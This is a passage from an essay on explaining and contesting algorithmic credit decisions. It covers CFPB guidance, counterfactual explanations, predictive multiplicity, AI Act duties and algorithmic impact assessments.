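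The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to modern models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB did not accept complexity as an excuse and concluded, as the moral argument for intelligible decisions does, that a lender may not use an algorithm if it cannot give specific and accurate reasons.

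Circular 2023-03 dealt with the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. The Bureau warned lenders against choosing the closest listed reason when the real reason was something else. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient income" would probably not be an adequate explanation.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with 65 other documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. The Bureau cited a new policy of generally not issuing guidance. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), does not dispute the content of any of the documents. The notice calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final", as quoted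 in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but adds that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

The duty has not changed, because it comes from the Act and the regulation, and the circulars only set out how the Bureau read them. A lender that cannot identify its principal reasons still cannot state them, and an applicant can still sue. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, considers many of the withdrawn documents very useful in litigation and has published advice for lawyers on using them in court (NCLC, 2025). But applicants no longer have a regulator publicly committed to rejecting the excuse that a lender cannot identify its reasons. A lender could now argue for a looser reading of "specific reasons", and a court would have to decide without much help from the Bureau.

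### A refusal letter with two true reasons

Suppose the invented lender with the nine-weight network moves to Ohio and changes its euros to dollars. The applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000 receives this:

> We cannot approve your application. The principal reasons are: income insufficient for amount of credit requested; excessive obligations in relation to income.

Both reasons use the wording of the sample forms, and both are true, since a higher income or lower debt would have raised her score.

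Two other people have the same $20,000 of debt. One earns $34,900, scores 1.47 and misses approval by $100 of income. The other earns $10,000, scores −3 and would need $25,000 more. The lender can truthfully send all three applicants the same letter. The first of these two should reapply after her next small pay rise and the second should probably forget about the loan, but they can't tell from the letter how close they were to approval.

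Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders that use scoring systems may choose which reasons to report by any of several methods. For example, a lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. The leaflet formula scores income and debt separately. Suppose those who just passed earn $35,000 and owe $20,000 on average, while the average applicant earns $30,000 and owes $10,000. She then falls short only on income in the first comparison and only on debt in the second. Shapley values depend on the choice of reference in the same way.

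The commentary also lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender may cite "length of residence" and leave her to guess whether hers was too short. The US duty therefore forbids a lender to give no reason or a false one, but it does not guarantee that the applicant will understand the decision.

A counterfactual explanation would be more helpful, because it could tell the woman earning $34,900 that $100 more would have been enough. But such an explanation can be true and still mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whom a bank tells to reapply with $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34, and that having more than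 $14,000 will not hurt her. With a complex model, either assumption can be wrong, and she cannot tell from the explanation.

Günther and colleagues propose adding an "explanation card" that sets out the conditions under which the advice stays valid. In the Ohio case, the card would state that $5,000 more income is enough for the first applicant only if her debt does not grow. With another $1,000 of debt, her score would be 1.1 and the lender would refuse her again.

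One example card for a loan applicant, based on old German credit data, advises her to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it, but says this works only as long as she does not open a checking account. The condition is strange, but she is better off knowing about it. The card comes from a decision tree, whose rules are fairly easy to turn into such conditions. A bank using a deep network would have to search for them by testing many altered versions of her file, and might find that its advice holds only within a tiny range.

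### The deployer's missing evidence

All these explanations require facts that the organisation writing the letter may not have. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot describes how a decision can pass through a chain of models, data sources, software services and business rules that belong to different companies. An organisation that uses an AI service often has records of the inputs and outputs in its own systems, but not of the model version, settings or thresholds that produced the result.

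Suppose a lender uses a vendor's scoring service to refuse someone credit in March, the vendor updates the model in June, and the applicant asks for an explanation in November. If the lender runs the applicant's March file through the service again, it may get a different score, and any counterfactual it calculates will describe the updated model rather than the one used in March. The lender can comply only if the vendor kept the old version or the lender calculated and stored the explanation in March.

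This problem has little to do with hidden layers, since a lender could have it even with a table of twelve criteria if the vendor changed the point values and kept no copy of the old ones. It is probably common, because few firms in the British survey claimed to understand their third-party systems in depth.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions for use that cover, where applicable, the technical capabilities relevant to explaining the output and the information deployers need to interpret it. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could also supply explanation cards under Article 13, which deployers could use to write explanations under Article 86.

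Developers must also build systems that record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control. Hummel and colleagues add that deployers must tell people when a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, which matters because people won't ask for an explanation of a system they don't know about. The technical documentation gives the fullest account of the system, including its design, logic and parameters. However, the developer prepares it mainly for regulators, and Article 13 does not entitle the deployer to a copy. Market surveillance authorities can also obtain the source code in some circumstances.

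Instructions for use describe a system in general. A lender might learn from them that scores below 40 indicate a high risk and that the model is unreliable for people under 21, but not why one applicant scored 38. To find that out, the lender needs to be able to rerun the exact version of the model on her file with changes, or to have the vendor do so. The phrase "where applicable" also lets a developer argue that its system has no explanatory capabilities to describe.

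Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already applies, but the AI Act's Article 13 duties for developers and its duties on logs for deployers start only in December 2027. Until then, a European lender that buys its scores must explain its assessments without any help from the AI Act in getting the evidence. If the score comes from an agency, the *SCHUFA* judgment may also require the agency to explain it to the applicant, but does not require it to brief the lender.

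The lender therefore has to get the evidence by contract. Before it buys, it can require the vendor to keep every version of the model, report the version and settings behind each score, and rerun old files on request. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large vendor. But it still chose to rely on a score it could not explain, and neither Article 86 nor Article 18(8) contains an exception for a deployer that failed to obtain the facts.

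## Whether an explanation lets a person contest a decision

Suppose the lender has kept all its records and truthfully tells the refused applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned €5,000 more. She could look for a better-paid job and apply again. But if she is sure she would have repaid the loan on her present salary, she needs evidence that the lender misjudged her, and this explanation may not contain any.

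### Recourse, contestability and justification

Recourse is what a person can do to get a better decision next time, assuming the first one was correct. Contestability is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, object that explanations designed for recourse do not address whether the decision was justified. Such explanations help people work around a bad outcome, which shifts responsibility for it from the system's designers to the people affected.

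Huang and Grote describe recourse as cooperative and contestability as adversarial because the bank's interests differ in the two cases. A bank gains when an applicant becomes a safer borrower, so it has little reason to hide advice on how to become one. But it may lose money or face a lawsuit if she discovers an error, and she has to find it herself. Huang and Grote also distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they ask only for the weaker kind. Writers who disagree about whether explanations help people contest decisions often have different standards of evidence in mind.

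A justification gives reasons why a decision was right or lawful, regardless of how it was made. Huang and Grote use the word more broadly, to mean the argument for using a model at all.

### When an explanation clashes with common sense

Selbst and Barocas describe how explanations are supposed to expose errors. A person learns from the explanation what the model responds to and compares this with what she knows about the world. If the two conflict, she knows that something has gone wrong. This is how researchers noticed that a model had linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

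The method relies on intuition, which Selbst and Barocas consider powerful but unreliable. They distinguish models people cannot understand from models people can understand but whose patterns make no sense to them. A clear explanation helps only with the first problem. If the pneumonia model had linked survival to skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor could not have told whether this was a quirk of the data or a discovery. Selbst and Barocas also cite a company whose data showed that employees who installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Someone could easily guess that these employees were more enterprising, but the ease of guessing this is not evidence that it is true.

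They noticed this weakness in themselves while writing about the image classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. They disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow and had to look it up, though either version would have made a convincing story.

### An error somewhere nearby

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what a clash would prove if the person's intuition were correct. They begin by separating three decisions about the same person:

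$$d^* = y \qquad\quad d = 1 \;\text{ if }\; p(x) > \tau \qquad\quad \hat{d} = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau$$

In lending, $y$ is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision, $d^*$, approves exactly the people who would repay. Nobody knows in advance who they are, so the lender must rely on the applicant's features, $x$. The epistemically correct decision, $d$, approves her if the true probability that people with her features would repay, $p(x)$, is above the lender's threshold, $\tau$. The lender does not know that probability either, so its actual decision, $\hat{d}$, uses the model's estimate, $\hat{p}$, and a file, $\tilde{x}$, that may contain mistakes.

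If 60% of people with an applicant's features repay and the lender requires 75%, the epistemically correct decision is to refuse her, although she would probably have repaid. These standards measure the decision against the lender's own aims. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside discrimination and the question of whether 75% is a reasonable requirement.

They then construct an example with a single feature between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals the feature, and the lender requires more than 50%. The model gets this wrong. Its estimate rises to 100% at the midpoint and then falls again, so it approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. Four applicants show the consequences:

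| Feature | True probability | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Epistemically correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.74 | 74% | 52% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan at 0.26. She objects that such a small difference should not matter. She is right, but the model's error is the approval at 0.26, and her own refusal was correct. The applicant at 0.80 learns that she would have got the loan at 0.74 and makes the same objection, but in her case the refusal was wrong. The applicants cannot tell from the two explanations which of them was wrongly refused.

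LIME has a similar limitation. At 0.60 it reports that the model's estimate falls as the feature rises, although the true probability goes up. The model's estimates are therefore wrong, yet it correctly approves everyone nearby. LIME would report the same slope at 0.80, where the decision is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues also examine Anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to fix the model's decision, such as "anyone between 0.25 and 0.75 gets a loan". This condition contradicts the correct rule that anyone below 0.5 should be refused, but it does not show that approving someone at 0.55 is wrong.

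They prove in general that, under suitable conditions, if a correct intuition conflicts with a counterfactual or an Anchor, the model makes a wrong decision in some case similar to the person's. If the intuition conflicts with a LIME explanation, it follows only that one of the model's estimates for similar cases is wrong. Nearly every model makes some mistakes, so neither kind of conflict is enough to overturn a particular refusal.

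Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from real data, in which a model trained on German credit records refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved her for 1,382. It is hard to imagine a good reason for approving only the larger loan, but perhaps the model should have refused both requests. They picked the closest case they could find. The model was a decision tree that was right in about 68% of its test cases, when approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. The applicant would do better to complain that the lender should not be using such a model at all.

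Although the theorems limit what a clash can prove, they do not establish how often people who find one are right. A strange explanation may still be a good reason for the lender to review the decision, which is all that Huang and Grote's weaker standard requires.

### Wrong data and neglected facts

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal. The most straightforward is incorrect data. Suppose €5,000 of the refused applicant's €20,000 debt belongs to another woman with the same name. With the correct debt, $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0 and her score is 2, above the cut-off of 1.5. A lender that trusts its own model then has to approve her. To win this argument, she needs to see her file and have someone run the model on the corrected version, but she doesn't need to understand hidden layers. Without the second run, she could prove that the file was wrong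 but not that the mistake had affected the decision.

Another kind is overruling evidence, a relevant fact that the model did not use. If software flags a student for cheating, she can produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The refused applicant might show that her debt is a student loan with no repayments due until after the new loan ends. The network has only one number for debt, so it cannot take this into account.

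Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker makes no more mistakes on average with extra evidence than without it, because it could always ignore the evidence. Real lenders are not ideal, and they usually have no model that accepts the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that it matters. In some cases, the applicant also has no evidence that a refusal is wrong. For example, a person with hopeless finances who is about to win the lottery would repay the loan, but she cannot prove it today.

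### A rival model that would approve her

The remaining kind of evidence comes from other models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers a network starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions for some individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that a person may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved her.

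Suppose someone finds another model that is as accurate as the lender's network on past loans. This model drops $h_2$, calculates the score as $2h_1$ and approves anyone who scores 1 or more. The refused applicant's $h_1$ is 0.5, so she scores exactly 1 and would get the loan. Must the lender now approve her?

The rival model approves everyone the lender's network approves, plus some others. Suppose this extra group contains 400 past borrowers. The models disagree only about these borrowers, so to be equally accurate overall, each must be right in 200 cases, which means that 200 borrowers repaid and 200 defaulted. These records support refusing the group if the lender requires a 75% chance of repayment, but favour neither model if it requires only 50%. Equal accuracy alone does not settle which model the lender should use, because accuracy counts refusing a good customer and making a bad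 loan as equally serious mistakes.

The lender could also object that the rival uses a lower cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.5, the rival would refuse her too. Unless the two scores are on different scales, the rival approves her because it accepts more risk, not because it considers her a safer borrower.

The origin of the rival model also matters. Anyone can copy the lender's network and add a line that approves one named person. The copy is just as accurate on past cases, but it proves nothing. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore count only models sampled from the lender's own selection process without regard to the applicant's file. If a rival gives her exactly the score she needs, people may suspect that someone designed it for her.

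A fair test would be for the lender to repeat its training, perhaps 200 times, with different random choices. Suppose 140 of the resulting models refuse her and 60 approve her. If the correct decision is to approve, 140 models are wrong, and if it is to refuse, 60 are wrong. At least 30% are therefore wrong about her either way. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this in general:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \;\ge\; \min\big(P(\text{approve}),\; P(\text{refuse})\big)$$

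The probability describes how often the lender's training process produces a model that misjudges her, not a 30% chance that her refusal was wrong. If she should have been refused, the 60 wrong models are the ones that would have approved her, and the lender didn't use any of those. A 30% minority is a good reason to review her case, but it does not show that the lender should reverse its decision. The case for reversal is strongest when the models split evenly, because the lender then cannot say why it used a model that refused her. But an even split may only mean that she is a borderline case, as some applicants will be under any cut-off.

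In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose the same minority share as a measure of how reliable a system is for one person. They want developers to give deployers a tool that calculates it for every applicant, and they acknowledge that this goes beyond the deployer's present duties. Their experiments show that developers must vary the training data as well as the settings, or they will miss much of the disagreement between models. However, they counted any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy as comparable. That margin is too wide, because when the best model is right in about 78% of cases, it includes models that are right in only about 68%.

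The amount of disagreement between similarly accurate models varies. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two such models for a selective American university, and the models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that even a large number of good models may agree about most people.

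Disagreement between models also matters less if people make the decisions. Lee and colleagues randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications, and a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the university used no cut-off score, whereas a bank that automates small loans has nobody to review each application.

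### Errors that counterfactuals can reveal

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, at least for discrimination. They imagine Kenji, a job applicant who would have been hired with one more year of experience and would also have been hired if he were white. The employer might tell him only about the experience, because that is the smaller change. Huang and Grote think he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race. This is consistent with the theorems of Freiesleben and colleagues. If the employer may not consider race at all, Kenji's complaint is that the model depended on his race, and the counterfactual shows that it did in his case.

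Finding the right counterfactual can take many attempts. A model might still reject someone if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were changed. With ten protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

Counterfactuals can also help someone argue that a generally sound pattern does not apply to them. Huang and Grote's example is Yaojun, whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. With the explanation, he can identify which assumption to challenge and cite his diagnosis as evidence that it does not hold for him, but he needs to know a fair amount of medicine to do so.

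They find that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to expose wrong data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She will notice the error only if the explanation happens to mention that ratio and gives a limit that her true ratio already meets. It would be easier to show her the records.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own, which makes it harder for a lender to choose whichever true explanation suits it best. The number of questions has to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People may also not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote would provide a short document about the model's performance and, where necessary, a case worker. They accept that this would cost more and leave open how much cost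 is tolerable.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to the evidence they describe. Their argument is convincing for a person's own data, and the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment gives some support for a right to know how changes in the data would have altered the result. The argument is less convincing for rival models, because a right to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied" does not obviously cover 200 networks that the lender never used.

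### A good reason and the real one

Górski argues that better technical explanations are not the solution because they create a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender formally complies with the law by sending information that the customer cannot use. In research he cites, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret texts in which a program had highlighted the passages that influenced its output.

Górski's alternative builds on his distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and the reasons that support it. A judge who consults an expert cannot simply write that the expert has decided the case. Górski thinks a bank should likewise set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them to the refusal, not just report a low score. In his view, only this kind of justification fulfils the right to an explanation.

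Such a letter would let the applicant dispute the facts, the rule or the way the bank applied it. But a bank that writes its justification after the decision may give a respectable reason that had nothing to do with it. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes an earlier study of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every case in the data. Gender influenced one of them, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A letter citing income and tax history would fit the decisions of both models, so a woman refused because of her gender could spend her whole appeal disputing the bank's view of her taxes.

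Górski accepts that the stated reasons for a decision can differ from its real causes, but he suggests that language models could write justifications, with a set of logical rules to help prevent errors. The bank could then easily produce a plausible reason for any refusal, including one it ought to reverse.

His comparison with judges leaves out the safeguards around them. An appeal court can check a judge's reasons against the law and the evidence, and other parties can demand that the court apply the same reasoning to them. The lender's reasons need a similar check. Suppose it tells the refused applicant that her debt is more than half her income, which is true and sounds prudent. The counterfactual about €5,000 more income, which seemed useless for contesting the decision, shows that the lender would approve someone who earns €35,000 and owes €20,000. That person's debt is also more than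 half their income. The lender does not follow the rule it cited, so the rule cannot justify refusing her.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explainable AI "fool's gold". They suggest using models that people can interpret directly, where appropriate, and think it better to face the possible loss of accuracy openly. With such a model, the lender can at least give the reason it actually used. In *Making review rights usable*, published on the site Contestability as a comment on draft rules in Colorado, master's student Kerry Thornhill proposes that when people are involved in a decision, institutions should record what the human reviewer considered at the time. This would make it harder to invent reasons later.

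A bank that keeps its deep network can adopt its grounds for refusal in advance and test each letter before sending it. If the letter gives the applicant's debt as the reason, the bank can lower the debt in her file to an acceptable level and run the network again. If the result is still a refusal, her debt may have played no part in the decision, or another ground may have been sufficient by itself. The bank should find out which before it gives her that reason.

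## The argument from opacity to impact assessments

A bank that checks every refusal letter against its network still looks at one applicant at a time. It could send 10,000 accurate letters and never notice that the network refuses recent immigrants far more often than other people with the same finances. Someone would have to examine the system as a whole to notice this, preferably before the bank starts using it.

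An impact assessment does this. It is a documented examination, before and during use, of whom a system may harm and how the organisation responsible will prevent the harm. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), a study of assessments in fields from city budgets to human rights, adds that an assessment also assigns responsibility for the effects. Three other instruments are easy to confuse with it:

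| Instrument | When | Who usually produces it | What it examines | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | After a decision | The deployer | Why a decision came out as it did | The decision subject |
| Impact assessment | Before use, then at intervals | The developer or deployer | Possible harm to anyone the system affects | Regulators, the public, the organisation itself |
| Audit | Often once the system is in use | An outside or internal auditor | How the system actually behaves | Whoever ordered the audit, or a regulator |
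| Conformity check | Before sale | The developer or a certifier | Whether a product meets set standards | Regulators and buyers |

People do not use the words "audit" and "assessment" consistently. Andrew Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, treats the two as closely related, and some audits would count as assessments under another name. The distinction between an assessment and a conformity check matters more, because a system can do harm while working exactly as specified. Data & Society gives the example of facial recognition, where a wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest. An accuracy standard might prevent that, but a perfectly accurate system can still frighten people away from a demonstration, and checking it against an accuracy standard would not reveal that harm.

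### From construction projects to algorithms

Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on American environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, federal agencies must study how a proposed project would affect the human environment before going ahead with it. The requirement also applies to private projects that need federal money or permits. The resulting statements can run to hundreds of pages. They have not stopped environmental damage, but *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) reports that the statements made agencies more sensitive to environmental values and kept the public better informed.

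US legislators extended the idea to privacy in 2002, requiring federal agencies to assess how they handled personal information. Selbst recounts that a group of researchers proposed a "social impact statement" for algorithms in 2016, with questions for developers to answer at the design stage, before launch, and after launch. He proposed impact statements for predictive policing the following year.

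Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute published the best-known proposal, for public agencies, in April 2018. Before buying a system, an agency would announce it, assess its likely effects on different communities, plan how outside researchers could examine it, and invite comments. People could then challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court. Reisman and colleagues put these steps before the purchase partly because the agency can still demand then that the vendor waive trade secrecy.

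Impact assessments were meant to prevent cases like the one in New Orleans, where the company Palantir gave the police its data analysis platform for free. Because the city didn't buy the system, it attracted less attention from the city council than a purchase would have. After journalists revealed that the police were using it to predict crime, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

An impact assessment can go out of date faster for an algorithm than for a dam, because a developer can retrain a model overnight, while a dam stays roughly as the assessor described it. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted agencies to renew their assessments regularly, perhaps every two years.

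### The case for compulsion

The argument from opacity to compulsory assessments has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Explanations of individual decisions do not reveal harm to groups.
2. Nobody can foresee how an opaque model will behave by inspecting it.
3. Testing, documentation and consultation before use can find some of what inspection misses.
4. Organisations have too little reason to do this work unprompted.
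5. The law should therefore make them do it.

The premise about groups comes mainly from Edwards and Veale's *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), which warns of a "transparency fallacy". Their example is online consent, where people tick a box under a privacy policy they have not read, and the tick legitimises what the company does without giving them any control. A right to explanation could become a similar formality, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it. Their *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) notes that hardly anyone except journalists and insiders had made effective use of the older right to request one's own data.

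They also suspected that explanations would work worst for the people most likely to ask for them. Someone who finds a decision bizarre probably has an unusual file, and methods that replace the model with a simpler one tend to represent unusual files poorly. Nobody had tested this suspicion. A counterfactual that a bank calculates on its actual model would avoid the problem.

Harm to a group could remain hidden even if every individual received a perfect explanation. Suppose 1,000 recent immigrants and 1,000 other people with the same range of incomes and debts apply for loans, and the network refuses 300 of the immigrants and 100 of the others. Each refused applicant gets a letter saying, truthfully, that €200 more a month would have been enough. If all 400 compared letters, they would discover that three-quarters of them were immigrants. But the same would be true if the lender had refused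 10% of each group and three times as many immigrants as others had applied. To distinguish the two cases, they would also need to know how many people in each group the lender approved, which the refusal letters don't include.

A counterfactual can show that a model used race in one person's case, as it did for Kenji, but it helps much less when the model uses something that is only correlated with group membership, such as regular transfers abroad.

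The premise about inspection is true of large networks only if "inspecting" means reading the weights. The lender could have run its network on the 2,000 files before launch and measured both refusal rates, provided it knew which applicants were recent immigrants.

Selbst gives a medical example of what testing adds. Suppose a reasonable doctor would always catch a certain cancer, but doctors in practice miss it in 20% of cases and an opaque program misses it in 15%. A hospital that adopts the program saves lives. But patients whose cancer the program misses may have no claim for negligence, because using the better tool was reasonable. If tests had shown that the program failed mainly in certain groups of patients, the developer could have told doctors when to distrust it.

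When something goes wrong, documentation helps investigators find out which design choice caused it. Consultation can supply facts that no dataset contains. An immigrants' association could have told the lender that many of its members send money to their parents every month and never miss a payment on anything.

Selbst supports the premise about incentives by arguing that developers have the expertise to estimate a system's effects but too little reason to do so, while the public has no other way to find out. Lending is a good example. A lender that wrongly refuses a good customer loses the profit on her loan, but the loss never appears in its accounts. If it looked for such mistakes and recorded them, it would create evidence for anyone who wanted to sue it. Some companies assess themselves voluntarily, but not always in time. Facebook agreed to a human rights assessment of its role in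 Myanmar only after the violence there.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs more support, because a legislature could instead ban a dangerous use or regulate it directly. Selbst accepts that facial recognition might call for this. He also concedes that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law, and that using it to require assessments could then be a mistake. He answers that without the information from assessments, lawmakers would lack some of what they need to know to regulate. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), warns that a comprehensive assessment may take too long and cost too much, and Reisman and colleagues did not want agencies to assess their spell-checkers. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that can seriously harm people in ways that nobody yet understands well enough to write a specific rule.

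### How assessments and explanations can feed each other

Edwards and Veale did not propose assessments as a replacement for explanations. The GDPR's assessments are meant for builders and regulators, and companies do not have to publish them. Kaminski and Malgieri (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Under the GDPR*, think the same assessment can also serve individuals. They want companies to use it to produce "multi-layered explanations", which *Multi layered Explanations from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in the GDPR* presents as a circular process instead of a single statement. The layers include general information about the algorithm and explanations of how it treats groups.

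At the bank, the process might begin with an assessment that finds the refusal rates of 30% and 10%. The bank reports the gap in its letters to refused immigrants, which gives them evidence they could not have gathered themselves. One of them replies that the transfers abroad in her file are gifts, not debts. The bank learns from her reply what to look for, and in its next assessment it tests how the network treats such transfers.

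The gap would give her a reason to demand a review, though it would not prove that the bank was wrong to refuse her. The scheme's weakness is that the bank may not tell her. An organisation that finds an embarrassing difference between groups has an obvious motive to leave that layer out, so the scheme works only if someone can make the organisation disclose the results. Mike (2026) also treats the two instruments as complementary, concluding that explanations are necessary for contesting a decision but not sufficient without safeguards such as assessments and real human oversight.

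### Harms that nobody foresees

Opacity may undermine impact assessments as well as explanations, because people can assess in advance only the harms they can foresee. Christian Sandvig, who had earlier worked on methods for auditing online platforms, raised this problem before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, according to openparliament.ca. He distinguished the foreseeable harms of algorithms from the unforeseeable ones, and feared that the unforeseeable group was "quite large". In many of the scandals, he said, the system did something that no one would have wanted.

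A harm can be foreseeable even if nobody wanted it. No sensible developer wants a face recognition system that makes more errors for some groups than for others, but a developer can find out whether it does by testing it on those groups. Some of the scandals Sandvig describes may therefore have happened because developers did not check for the harm.

His objection is much harder to answer when nobody knows which group to test. Suppose the lender's network lowers people's scores for shopping at three in the morning. The assessors compare men with women, young with old, and immigrants with everyone else, and find nothing alarming, but they never think to test night-shift nurses. If the lender used a table of points with a row for the time of purchases, an assessor would read that row and soon wonder who shops at night. A deep network has no such row, so its opacity weakens the assessment by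 depriving assessors of clues about which groups to test.

A larger test before launch would not necessarily help. If night-shift nurses make up one applicant in 400, a test on 2,000 old files contains about five of them, and refusing all five would barely change the overall refusal rate. In a year with 200,000 applications, about 500 would come from night-shift nurses, enough to show a pattern if anyone collected their complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes systems for collecting such reports, on the grounds that individual reports can reveal unexpected harms and combining them makes it possible to act.

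Repeated assessments could then test for whatever the reports suggest. *Mandating Human Rights Impacts Assessments in the AI Act*, by Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, similarly calls for assessments from a system's conception until after its deployment. Repeated assessment is a good reply to Sandvig, but it gives up part of the original promise to prevent harm. The first few hundred nurses would still have been refused, and those who blamed their own finances would have had no reason to report anything.

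### Paperwork and convenient numbers

Under most proposals, the organisation that wants to use a system assesses it. Reisman and colleagues warned that an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". Katyal also warns that without a commitment to underlying principles, an assessment can become a mere procedure, open to the self-interest of those who draft it. She suggests protecting employees who disclose what the company left out.

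Selbst expects assessments to improve the design of systems only in organisations that feel a social obligation and want to do more than comply. He still thinks assessments are worth requiring because every organisation would have to produce information for lawmakers and the public. This may be too optimistic, because a company that regards the assessment as paperwork can answer every question vaguely, and lawmakers would then learn little.

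Assessors may also measure whatever is easiest to measure. Data & Society distinguishes an impact, which is something an assessor can record, from the harm. In hiring, the impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job. In 2016 Menlo Park, California, commissioned a study of a proposed development. The consultants expressed the development's effects on schools, street safety and jobs as a single figure, the cost or benefit to the city's budget. That made the effects easy to compare, but a worse education for local children counted only to the extent that it cost the city money. Chiara and Galli compare three kinds of assessment in EU law and discuss the measurement of impacts as one of the shortcomings the three share.

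The satirical paper "A Mulching Proposal" imagines an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into food, then checks it for fairness, accountability and transparency. Selbst uses this example to argue against fixed questionnaires, which can cover only the problems their designers anticipated. He would ask developers open questions, such as why they chose their data and what effects they expected from that choice. Open questions leave more room for unwelcome answers, but also for evasive ones, so someone has to read the answers critically.

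Outside reviewers could test a lender's network on groups that the lender had not thought of, or had preferred not to test. Data & Society argues that an organisation is accountable only if somebody else can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Ho and colleagues complain in *Outsider Oversight* that policies on audits and assessments have neglected such third parties, although regulators of finance, health and the environment have long experience with them. Trade secrecy need not prevent outside review. Edwards and Veale suggest that reviewers work in secure facilities, like those in which statistics offices let outside analysts use confidential data.

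Someone would have to pay these reviewers and act on their findings. Edwards and Veale wrote in 2018 that Europe's data protection authorities were badly underfunded and had few technically trained staff. Publishing the assessments would not solve this by itself. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent* (2026) cites Kemper and Kolkman's finding that disclosure leads to accountability only where a critical audience can interpret the information and act on it.

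### Does the argument need opacity?

Suppose the lender replaces its network with a table of points and publishes it on its website. One row gives 100 points for five years at the same address. An immigrant who arrived three years ago cannot earn those points, however reliably she pays her bills. Anyone can read the row, but it does not show how many immigrants will fall below the cut-off because of it. That depends on their other points, so someone has to run the table on real applicants' data to find out.

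British public bodies have long assessed the impact of rules that anyone can read. Edwards and Veale describe the equality impact assessments that used to accompany every new government policy in the United Kingdom, whether or not it involved a computer. Robodebt used a computer, but its income averaging was simple arithmetic, and an official who had tried it on one fruit picker's file before launch would have found a false debt.

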